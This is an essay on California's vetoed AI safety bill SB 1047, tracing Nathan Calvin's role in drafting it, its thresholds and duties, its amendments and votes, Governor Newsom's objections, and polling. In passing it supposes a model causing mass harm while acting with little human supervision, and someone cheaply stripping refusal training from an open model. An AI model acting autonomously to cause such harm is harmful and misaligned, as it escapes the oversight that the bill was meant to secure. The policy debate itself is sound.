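# Nathan Calvin on Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the lessons drawn from it

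## What SB 1047 would have required, and Calvin's part in it

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, whose full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have required companies that train the largest AI models to plan and test against catastrophes, such as a biological attack prepared with a model's help, and would have let the state sue companies that didn't. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer, helped him write it. In a release from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Calvin called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". A narrower successor, SB 53, became law exactly a year later.

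Calvin was then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of a nonprofit that does technical research on AI risk. He is now general counsel and vice president of state affairs at Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that also backed the bill in 2024, when it was called Encode Justice. His Encode staff biography, *Nathan Calvin*, lists a law degree and a master's in public policy from Stanford.

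### Which models and which harms

Very few models would have fallen under the bill. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, would also have taken on a developer's duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Below that level, the company that trained the original model would have stayed responsible. From 2027, a state agency would have revised the operation thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which could only rise with inflation.

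The 10^26 figure came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Calvin discussed the bill on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, on 19 August 2024. He said that the largest models with public estimates had taken about 10^25 operations to train, and that he expected the next generation to pass the threshold in 2025. So the bill as it stood that month would not have applied to any existing model.

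The bill would have required developers to guard against "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the act would be a serious crime when committed by a person, and other harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the model had not materially contributed.

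### What developers would have had to do

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for critical harm, including harm from later modifications, and when it would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer would have published the protocol with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full version.

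The bill would have required the developer to run the tests, record them in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put safeguards in place before releasing a model. It would have barred release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. A senior executive would have signed an annual statement to the Attorney General, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident such as the theft of a model.

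The shutdown duty led to a public quarrel. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who opposed the bill, wrote that it applied to open-source models, which anyone can copy and alter. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that this "just is false", and the final text supports him. It defined "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a model and any copies "controlled by a developer". Looser wording in an April version, which covered copies in the custody or control of "a person", may explain some of the confusion.

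The exemption did not solve a harder problem for open models, one that Calvin granted critics raised in good faith. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care against harm from other people's modifications. Calvin imagined a future version of Llama, Meta's open model, that could easily find unknown flaws in critical infrastructure. Meta trains it to refuse such requests and publishes it, then someone removes the refusals for a small sum and causes a catastrophe. Calvin thought it would be wrong for Meta to disclaim all responsibility for such a foreseeable outcome. Supporters of open release thought the model worth publishing anyway. Under the bill, courts would have decided how much testing and how many safeguards were enough.

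Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and the bill listed evidence relevant to it, such as the quality of the company's safety plan and how it compared with those of its peers. Only the Attorney General could sue over a breach of the safety duties. For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. Damages were also possible. The bill gave injured people no new right to sue, but an Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis, reproduced on CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) page, noted that existing law should already let them sue a negligent developer. Calvin also stressed this point, saying companies wrongly believed that software had a general immunity, as though the common law held that "If the harm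 is caused by a computer, then you're off the hook."

The bill would have protected employees who reported a violation to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This would have covered warnings about a dangerous model even if the employer had broken no law and the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply. Companies would also have had to offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

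SB 1047 would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's safety guidance and its regulations on thresholds and audits. The governor would have chosen five members and legislative leaders the other four. The bill proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, for researchers and startups that could not afford their own. It provided only for a consortium to design the cluster, and only if the legislature funded that work.

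### How Calvin came to the bill

Calvin said the initiative came from Wiener. The senator became interested in the risks of AI after hearing people in San Francisco talk about them, and in 2023 he published an intent bill, a statement of aims without working detail. He then looked for organisations to help turn it into legislation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice became co-sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help draft a bill and campaign for it. Calvin said their job was putting "technical meat on the bones", and he described Wiener as closely involved in the details throughout. Encode, in its biography of Calvin, gives him a more prominent part, saying he "spearheaded collaboration" with the senator and with Encode.

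The co-sponsors did not all want the same things from the bill. Calvin's organisation based its case on catastrophic risk, citing a 2023 statement by hundreds of experts and industry leaders on the danger of extinction. Economic Security California Action worried about market power, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled much of the computing that smaller firms needed. It defended a clause that would have forced cloud companies and model developers to publish uniform prices, but the clause was removed by the end of the summer.

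Calvin said SB 1047 turned promises the companies had already made, to the White House and at an international meeting in Seoul, into law. He called the result "pretty remarkably modest and deferential to companies". It contained no licensing and no government testing, and a developer that had taken reasonable care would not be liable merely because its model had done harm. He estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training. But he also thought the bill was a significant step, about the size of the European Union's AI Act. The two descriptions are slightly at odds, but the bill's enforcement provisions reconcile them. Calvin observed that companies that say they want regulation often want the state to impose their current practice on everyone else and then let them "self-certify" that they follow it. The bill's underlying safety tests were familiar,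 but an outside auditor and a penalty tied to training costs would have ended that arrangement.

In the spring, industry associations told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill did more than write down existing promises, and that it went further than any voluntary commitment, federal guidance or foreign law. They objected in particular to the new concept of "hazardous capability" and to a definition of covered models that included fine-tuning by customers. Those were fair objections to the spring text, but the final version dropped the "hazardous capability" concept and covered fine-tuning only in projects costing more than $10 million.

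### The amendments of summer 2024

The original definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well. It had no cost test, so it would have covered more and more developers as computing grew cheaper. Wiener added the $100 million condition in June, and Calvin said complaints about the burden on startups had partly prompted it.

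A larger set of changes followed on 15 August, after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had written to say that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, went through them one by one. The main differences between the earlier versions and the final text were these:

| | Earlier versions, April to July | Final text |
|---|---|---|
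| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance (April) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with the Board of Frontier Models |
| Company's compliance statement | Under penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" |
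| Civil penalties | For any violation | For actual harm or an imminent threat |
| Safety plan | Sent to the Division | Published with redactions |
| First outside audits | 2028 | 2026 |

The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed the companies' certifications, issued guidance and charged fees. Anthropic doubted that California could run a new regulator well, and Calvin saw "some fair points" in the worry about finding enough money and technical talent. The state's budget deficit was another reason to drop the division. The perjury clause had led to claims that the bill would send startup founders to prison. Calvin thought this claim was wild even before the clause was removed, because perjury requires a deliberate lie and the bill did not cover startups.

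Most of this softened the bill, but publishing safety plans and the earlier audits were new burdens, and the rules for auditors, previously guidance, became binding. By late August, Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, was describing SB 1047 as primarily a transparency bill in *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. Calvin, his guest, mostly agreed but added that the legislature would still be starting to spell out what reasonable care meant for a frontier developer, including cybersecurity and testing.

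The concessions did not quiet the opposition. Calvin remarked on 19 August that "the intensity of the opposition has kind of increased in volume" even as Wiener addressed objections. He suspected that many opponents cared less about the details than about stopping all regulation of models at the first attempt. *Floor Alert* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce sent to legislators after the amendments, fits his remark. It called the bill flawed at its core and said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it. The Chamber wanted a national approach and noted that many of its members had signed the White House commitments, which Calvin wanted to make binding.

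### Supporters, opponents and the votes

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill. So did the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, the service workers' union SEIU, a few AI startups and Elon Musk. Anthropic did not formally support the bill, but wrote after it was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

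Calvin named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as perhaps the bill's loudest opponent. Google and the trade association TechNet worked against it more quietly. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, dismissed many of the risks as science fiction. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, also opposed the bill, as did OpenAI, which asked for federal rules instead. Wiener answered that he would welcome a strong federal law overriding his own, but that getting one would be "an uphill fight" (Los Angeles Times, *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*, 2024).

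A California bill goes through committees and a floor vote in each house, and if the second house amends it, the first must vote again to accept the changes. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the official history on FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) page, the bill passed the Senate 32–1 on 21 May and the Assembly 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text 30–9 a day later. The Senate votes partly support Calvin's impression that opposition hardened. The noes rose from one to nine on a milder bill, but the ayes fell by only two, so most of the new noes probably came from senators who had not voted in May.

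Published totals for the Assembly vote differ. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41–9, and Senator Scott Wiener's office gave 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists 48 ayes and 16 noes by name. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, so Ghaffary's figure probably comes from a count taken before voting had finished.

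The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on 9 September, and he had until the end of the month to act. A governor can sign a bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it and return it to the house where it began. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047 had passed with 30 votes in the Senate and 48 in the Assembly. The last entry in the bill's history, dated the day of the veto, lists the Senate's consideration of the veto as pending.

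## The governor's reasons for the veto and Calvin's answers

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable penalties for bad actors. He also disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating risks to national security. He wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

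Calvin had argued much the same on 80,000 Hours in August. He would have preferred a federal law, but Congress had failed for years to pass even a data privacy bill, and Congress could still override a state law later. He thought states had more power than they realised. His example was Proposition 12, a California ballot measure that bars the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small cages, even if the pigs were raised in another state. The pork industry sued, and the Supreme Court let the measure stand.

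The governor and the bill's drafters agreed that the state should act but differed over the kind of law it needed. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, ignored what people used them for, and was not based on evidence.

Calvin responded to the veto in general terms the same day, without addressing each of the governor's objections. In the release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, he said that experts had warned of catastrophic threats that "may materialize quickly" and that people wanted their leaders to act. His detailed answers came before the veto, when he was at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and was responding to other critics who had raised the same points. He gave them in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on 19 August 2024 and in a debate on The Cognitive Revolution later that month.

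### Small models and false security

Newsom wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He gave no example, but an obvious one would be a model trained on viral genomes.

Calvin had already conceded the premise. He told 80,000 Hours that the objection was "quite fair" and that the threshold would produce "important false negatives", dangerous models that the bill did not cover. He defended the threshold partly because it was clear. He compared it to a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, which is also arbitrary, and said that a cleverer rule that varied with the traffic would be hard to write clearly. If the bill had covered any model that someone judged dangerous after testing, startups would not have known whether it applied to them.

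He also doubted that a state could do much about cheap models. If someone could make a very dangerous model for $10,000, "it's just going to be out there", whatever California's liability law required. Calvin wanted the bill to target projects large enough for a state law to influence. That is a good reason not to regulate $10,000 models, but it doesn't cover the wide range between $10,000 and $100 million. A state can easily regulate a company that spends $5 million on a model, because the company has an address, investors and lawyers.

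For that middle range Calvin needed a different argument, and the one he gave works for general models. He said that systems trained with about 10^25 operations had shown little sign of being very dangerous, while the developers of the next generation admitted that they didn't know what it would be able to do. He recalled that people had worried about GPT-4 when GPT-3 came out, and that GPT-4 had not made bad actors much more capable. The 10^26 threshold marked where this uncertainty began. But this reasoning assumes that danger grows with size, which Newsom doubted for specialised models.

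Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Calvin, asked what would happen if better algorithms made powerful models much cheaper. Calvin expected efficiency to improve by a single-digit multiple each year. If it suddenly improved 10,000-fold, he said, "this bill is not going to do that much". He called the threshold a bet on worlds in which the dangerous systems are large and expensive.

The bet looked weaker within a month, when OpenAI released its o1 models in mid-September. These models work through a problem at length before answering. In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed what this meant for laws based on training computation. One of them, Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and the bill's first public critic, said the o1 models led the benchmarks even though they appeared to fall outside SB 1047, because much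 of their improvement came from computing power spent while answering. He said the smallest of them might have been far below the threshold, but he still expected developers to keep building larger models.

Ball's example supports the governor's argument better than the specialised models in his veto message do. The $100 million threshold was fixed, so a highly capable general model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the law until the legislature amended it.

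Even so, the objection is a reason to regulate more models, and Newsom used it to reject a bill that regulated a few. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who shared some of Ball's doubts about SB 1047, found the message "extremely puzzling" for this reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill and answered the message line by line in his newsletter, thezvi, thought a lower threshold would obviously not have made Newsom more likely to sign. He also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who pointed out that there are good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping barriers low for startups.

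A false sense of security could still be a reason to oppose a partial law if it led people to neglect the risks the law left out. Newsom did not show that SB 1047 would have this effect, and his record suggests he didn't think other partial laws would. He said he had signed over a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, each of them partial because it addressed a specific risk. He was right that SB 1047's threshold would miss some dangerous models, but that was a reason to widen the bill or pass a second one.

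### Basic functions and real uses

Newsom complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted the law to take into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. This is use-based regulation, in which the rules depend on what people do with a model.

R Street, a think tank that opposed the bill, made a fuller case for this approach the day after the veto. It argued that regulators should focus on the outputs and performance of AI systems, not their underlying capabilities. American law already works this way for most technologies. The federal agencies for aviation, for food and drugs, and for road safety each oversee AI within their own fields, and people who are harmed can sue. On this view, regulating the model itself holds back every good use of it to prevent harms that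 may never happen.

On The Cognitive Revolution, Calvin responded to a blunter version of this argument. Andreessen Horowitz had called for no liability at the level of the model, because cyberattacks and terrorism are already crimes. Calvin was sympathetic to that idea for e-mail and social media, but he thought there was "a very real chance" that advanced AI was a different sort of technology, for which blaming only the user would not make sense.

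Mowshowitz explained why it might not. He wrote that SB 1047 concerned whether a model was safe to release, and once the developer had dealt with that question, customers could use the model for anything. A use-based law, by contrast, burdens basic functions, because everyone who uses AI has to show that they are using it properly. More importantly, people can quickly turn a general model to any purpose, and if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can take it back. In *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) imagined al-Qaeda fine-tuning one of Meta's models for terrorism, and wondered whether al-Qaeda would comply with California's rules.

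Ball (2024), in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, called Newsom wise to reject a bill that was "biting off more than it could chew". For instance, it would have made data centres identify their customers, a requirement hardly anyone had debated. But Ball dreaded the alternative, use-based regulation. He argued that lawmakers usually promise to confine it to "high stakes" uses, but that the definition then grows. "Critical infrastructure", he noted, already includes casinos and ballparks. One of Newsom's executive orders required companies bidding for state contracts to document how they used generative AI, and Ball compared this to filing paperwork whenever you want to do something new with a computer.

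On the podcast, Rozenshtein defended rules for particular professions. A lawyer who drafts a brief with AI has a duty to check that the model hasn't invented the cases cited, and he thought regulators would have to work out similar duties sector by sector. He is probably right about harms of that kind, since a court knows who filed the brief and can punish them, but the threat of losing a professional licence would not deter a terrorist.

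### Two models under two tests

Suppose one company spends $120 million training a general model with 2.4 × 10^26 operations, and sells it to offices to summarise e-mail. Another spends $5 million training a specialised biology model from scratch. At the same price per operation, $5 million buys 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's compute threshold.

| | SB 1047's test | A use-based test |
|---|---|---|
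| $120 million model, summarising office e-mail | Applies in full | Asks for little, unless the e-mail contains sensitive data |
| Same model, turned to planning an attack | Might expose the danger before release | Forbids the use, but the attacker ignores the rule |
| $5 million biology model, in a known laboratory | Does not apply | Applies, because the setting is high-risk |
| Same model, in an attacker's hands | Does not apply | Forbids the use, but the attacker ignores the rule |

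The first row partly supports Newsom's complaint. The developer of a product that summarises e-mail would have had to write a safety plan, test for critical harm and pay for an audit. Calvin estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the training cost, which here would be between $1.2 million and about $11 million. But the offices that used the product would have had no obligations under the bill. And a general model that can summarise e-mail may also be able to write code and answer questions about chemistry, which is why the bill would have required tests of the model itself.

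The biology model supports Newsom's other complaint. Its developer would have had no duty under SB 1047 to test it or to plan for its misuse. This gap applied to small models that weren't built on a covered model. If the company had instead spent its $5 million fine-tuning someone else's covered model, the original developer would have stayed responsible.

A use-based law would handle the biology model better as long as the model stayed in a known laboratory. Neither law does much once an attacker has it. Rules for suppliers might help, because they don't depend on the attacker's cooperation. Steve Newman, another guest on The Cognitive Revolution, mentioned the argument that DNA synthesisers could screen out dangerous sequences. This seems the most promising version of Newsom's approach, though he did not propose it in his veto message, and it would not stop a cyberattack.

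A state can have both a law with the use-based test, which fills a gap that SB 1047 left, and a law like SB 1047, which would have covered a danger that the test can only forbid.

### Whether the objections contradict each other

Wiener thought the veto message was incoherent. In the statement from his office, he summed up its criticisms as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He appeared to have a point, because Newsom faulted the bill both for leaving out small models and for burdening harmless uses of large ones.

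A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Gavin Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* offered a more coherent reading of the message, arguing that Newsom's actual complaint was about using size as the test. A crude test can both miss dangerous cases and catch harmless ones. Calvin's speed limit, for example, is too strict on an empty road and too lax in fog. So Newsom's two objections are compatible, and Wiener's summary was a little unfair.

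But on this reading, Newsom is committed to regulating AI by use, which would have consequences some of his allies would not have liked. After the veto, Pelosi thanked him for recognising the need to let "small entrepreneurs and academia" dominate AI. Mowshowitz pointed out that SB 1047 had left both groups alone, and that a law on deployment would hit them hardest. Use-based rules are also weakest against deliberate catastrophic misuse, yet Newsom had just agreed that the state must act before a catastrophe.

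### Evidence and timing

Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but he presumably meant a study of how fast AI systems are improving and what dangers follow. He pointed to work already under way at the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body writing guidance on national security risks, and at state agencies studying threats to California's infrastructure. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, made the same objection in *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024), saying that the bill's safety measures "lacked an evidence-based foundation".

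Wiener called this charge "patently absurd" because some of the world's leading AI experts had helped to craft the bill. This is a weak answer, because the experts' involvement is a reason to take the bill seriously but doesn't provide the analysis that Newsom asked for.

Calvin's better answer was that the bill did not depend on knowing how AI's risks would develop. On 80,000 Hours he said that anyone who was extremely confident about when these risks would or wouldn't appear was not engaging seriously. He liked liability because it adjusts to the facts. If a company tests for a danger, doesn't find it and releases a model that harms nobody, "you're good". The bill also required companies to take reasonable care and consider federal standards as they appeared, rather than follow detailed instructions that would go out of date. Calvin doubted that the idea of cybersecurity would be obsolete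 in two years.

Rodriguez replied that precautions cost money even if the risks turn out not to be real. Calvin agreed, but thought the cost was small compared with the cost of training. OpenAI had already published extensive safety work on GPT-4, and Anthropic arguably had the best model in the world while taking the same issues seriously. He compared the expense to home insurance, which people buy without knowing whether their house will burn down. He thought a few percent chance of a very bad outcome justified spending something.

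Calvin thought waiting for certainty was the worst option. The computing power used in training was growing at least exponentially, while SB 1047 had taken most of a year just to get through the legislature. If the state waited until the danger was incredibly clear, he said, "you're just going to be too late". On The Cognitive Revolution, he compared AI to a new virus that might die out or become a pandemic. He said shutting down society at that stage would be far too costly, but starting work on a vaccine would make sense.

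Ball, his opponent in that debate, made the best case for holding off. Americans can generally write and release software without anyone's permission, and they rarely face a successful lawsuit over its bugs. Ball thought this freedom had contributed a lot to the industry's success. He saw regulating models as a departure from it, and compared even a small step to being "a little bit pregnant". He was open to taking that step if there were strong evidence that AI would become dramatically more powerful within five to ten years, but in August 2024 he hadn't seen such evidence.

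Ball also disputed Calvin's claim that liability would cost little if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. He argued that after a large cyberattack, an ambitious prosecutor could bring a case even if investigators had learned only that the attacker used a certain model. A single judge's interpretation of "materially enabled" could then set the standard for the whole country. Calvin answered that courts already make law this way. He cited the opioid lawsuits against Purdue Pharma, which would have looked hard to win beforehand, as a sign that courts find someone responsible after a disaster. Ball's point weakens Calvin's claim, since large cyberattacks will happen whether or not AI is unusually dangerous. But the exposure would have been limited, because the state would have had to show that the developer had breached its duties.

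Ball and Calvin also disagreed about what would happen if the state waited. Ball expected Congress to act quickly once models did something frightening, as it had when COVID arrived. Calvin agreed that it would act quickly, but feared something like the Patriot Act, with a few national security officials making decisions in private, whereas strangers on Twitter had been able to find flaws in SB 1047 and get them fixed. Ball granted that this was the "major trade off" of his approach.

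Calvin had the stronger argument in that exchange, helped by Newsom's concession that the state cannot wait for a catastrophe. Having said that, Newsom can't also demand proof that only a catastrophe would provide. He can reasonably ask for tests and measurements, but the developers hold most of that evidence. Ball himself made this point after the veto, when he told Rozenshtein and colleagues that the leading labs knew far more than he did about where AI was heading, and that the law should start with transparency. SB 1047 would have made those labs run tests, record the results and publish their safety plans. Newsom's demand for evidence therefore supports keeping those parts of the bill, and counts mainly against the penalties and the fixed $100 million threshold.

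## How Calvin and his allies explained the defeat

On the day of the veto, Calvin called it a dangerous gamble but did not say why he thought Newsom had issued it. Most of his statement was about the future. He said the bill had "inspired a national movement for action on AI safety" and that "we're just getting started". He also said his organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, would keep pressing for a law in California.

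His allies stressed other things in the statements that appeared with his in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Wiener mainly argued that AI companies still faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", because voluntary promises are unenforceable and Congress was paralysed. Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode Justice, said the bill had energised young people across the country and that they would carry on. Only Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, explained the defeat. She blamed "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry", which she said wanted to keep its profits and its freedom from regulation.

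A few days later, Calvin told the Politico reporters White and Korte (2024), for *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, that the dispute had started as a fight within the tech world and grown into something wider. But he added that the bill's backers ultimately faced an industry "not used to substantive regulations", which was putting a lot of energy into keeping things that way. His explanation is close to Olle's, although he emphasised the industry's habits rather than its money. Other supporters speculated freely about Newsom's motives, but neither Calvin nor Olle did.

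### One man's decision

That autumn Calvin also gave an interview for Michaël Trazzi's documentary about the bill. He said that supporters had produced the best text they could, but that ultimately "just one person with his own beliefs is going to make a decision". He may have said this before the veto, since he used the future tense. He was right that the decision was Newsom's, but the remark doesn't explain why Newsom refused to sign.

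Newsom made the decision sound almost accidental. In the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), he recalled standing backstage at a conference while two AI leaders argued over whether he should sign the bill. Days before the veto, he said the outcome of such a bill depends on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are.

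Newsom's record suggests that the last caller mattered less than he implied. He had been mayor of San Francisco, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, is godfather to his oldest child. In 2023 and 2024, he vetoed union-backed bills to restrict driverless trucks. White and Korte thought the SB 1047 veto was one of his least surprising moves of the year, and the day before it, traders on prediction markets had put the bill's chances at only 33 percent. But he did not always side with the industry, and in 2024 he also signed a law limiting "addictive" social media feeds for children, which trade groups representing Meta and Google had opposed.

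Newsom also had a fiscal reason to veto the bill. California depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and booms and busts in tech had recently taken the state from a huge surplus to a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry behind the largest swings in that revenue.

### Lobbyists, donors and members of Congress

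There is good evidence of heavy lobbying. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that industry insiders lobbied the governor's office hard during the month Newsom had to decide. According to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist. How much opponents spent is less clear. The Los Angeles Times put Facebook and Google's lobbying spending at nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024, but that covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047.

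Supporters of the bill also lobbied Newsom. The co-sponsors counted over 4,000 calls to his office in September and over 7,000 signatures on a petition. So if lobbying decided the veto, it was because Newsom cared more about some of the people lobbying him than others.

Many supporters thought those people were his donors. Scott Alexander took up this theory on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources from the campaign for the bill. He focused on Ron Conway, an investor who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and rallied other tech figures to Newsom's side. The donation is on record, and White and Korte also listed Conway among the bill's opponents, but the claim that Newsom was returning a favour is an inference. Alexander wrote only that Conway "apparently lobbied" against the bill and "plausibly" headed the list of people the governor owed, and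 he admitted that he didn't fully understand why Conway opposed it.

The theory about Newsom's presidential ambitions is also an inference, though a reasonable one. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told White and Korte that angering tech donors is "a scary thing" for anyone considering a run in the next four to eight years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, listed those ambitions among several possible motives, but allowed that Newsom might sincerely have thought the bill would do harm.

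The opposition from Congress was unusual because it came from Wiener's own party. Zoe Lofgren, the top Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Newsom and to the speaker of the state Assembly. Before a key vote, she also personally urged state legislators to oppose the bill, but the Assembly passed it. Nancy Pelosi's opposition probably mattered more, since she is close to Newsom.

Supporters of the bill offered several theories about why Pelosi opposed it. Alexander mentioned her friends and donors in tech, her investments in AI, and the prospect that Wiener would run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. He called the last two conspiratorial, though White and Korte reported that the one about her daughter was widely believed. None of these sources shows that any of these factors changed her position.

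Calvin disagreed with her but took her reasons at face value. Speaking to 80,000 Hours on 19 August, he said her opposition was "a little bit painful" because he admired her. He thought she had relied on Fei-Fei Li's letter, which misdescribed the shutdown rule. He also thought she believed that it was too early for a law and that Congress should write it.

### Late objections and early drafting

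Wiener complained about the timing, saying he would have welcomed the governor's input "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes to the bill". The only evidence for this is his own word, but Newsom's office did sometimes negotiate earlier. When he vetoed the second truck bill, Newsom said he had offered amendments that its backers turned down.

Earlier contact might not have saved SB 1047 in any recognisable form, because Newsom objected to using a model's size as the test, and the whole bill depended on that test. But if Wiener had known this in the spring, he could at least have decided whether to redesign the bill or drop some of its duties.

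The bill's early drafts also hurt its chances. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, argued that the bill drew heavy criticism partly because the first version had arguably unnecessary perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that could have had far-reaching effects on open models. Calvin had accepted part of this in August, when he told 80,000 Hours that critics had spotted "real issues" and that the bill was better for it. But criticism of the old text, such as the claim about prison for startup founders, could persist after the text had changed.

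Drafting mistakes explain the growth of the opposition better than they explain the veto, because Newsom's message mentioned neither perjury nor open models. There is also little sign that the final bill would have crippled the industry, as some opponents had warned. Alexander tested this against stock prices. If investors had expected the bill to cut a company's value by 6 percent and had given it a one-in-three chance of becoming law, the company's shares should have risen by about 2 percent after the veto. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the market. The test is crude, since shares often move by 2 percent for other reasons and OpenAI has no traded shares, but it is some evidence against the direst predictions.

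### What the polls measured

The co-sponsors listed "77% of California voters" among the bill's supporters. The figure comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), which asked 800 people in May about a proposal to make AI companies test their most powerful systems. The question mentioned the power grid and biological weapons but gave no argument against the proposal. Olle's organisation, Economic Security California Action, claimed the support of 80 percent of voters nationally in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). Its national affiliate, Economic Security Project Action, had paid for the survey that produced this number and announced it in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), without giving the wording of the question.

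The opponents' poll was much worse. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, found more people against the bill than for it after telling respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats". By then the bill's $100 million threshold excluded such startups. Wiener told The American Prospect that the survey had the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen, meaning one designed to steer people towards an answer.

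The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, gave both sides' arguments in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). In September it wrote the questions for *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* with Dean Ball, an early critic of the bill.

| Poll (2024) | What the question told people | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | The dangers, with no arguments against | 77% | Not given |
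| AIPI, July | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Fines and lost jobs, with no arguments for | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September (national) | Wording not given | 80% | Not given |
| AIPI and Ball, September | Arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

The poll with Ball is the best of these, because an opponent of the bill helped word it. It suggests that the co-sponsors exaggerated their support but were right that most voters sided with them. Support was also fairly soft. When the same poll listed prominent people and groups on each side, 48 percent agreed more with the supporters and 33 percent with the critics.

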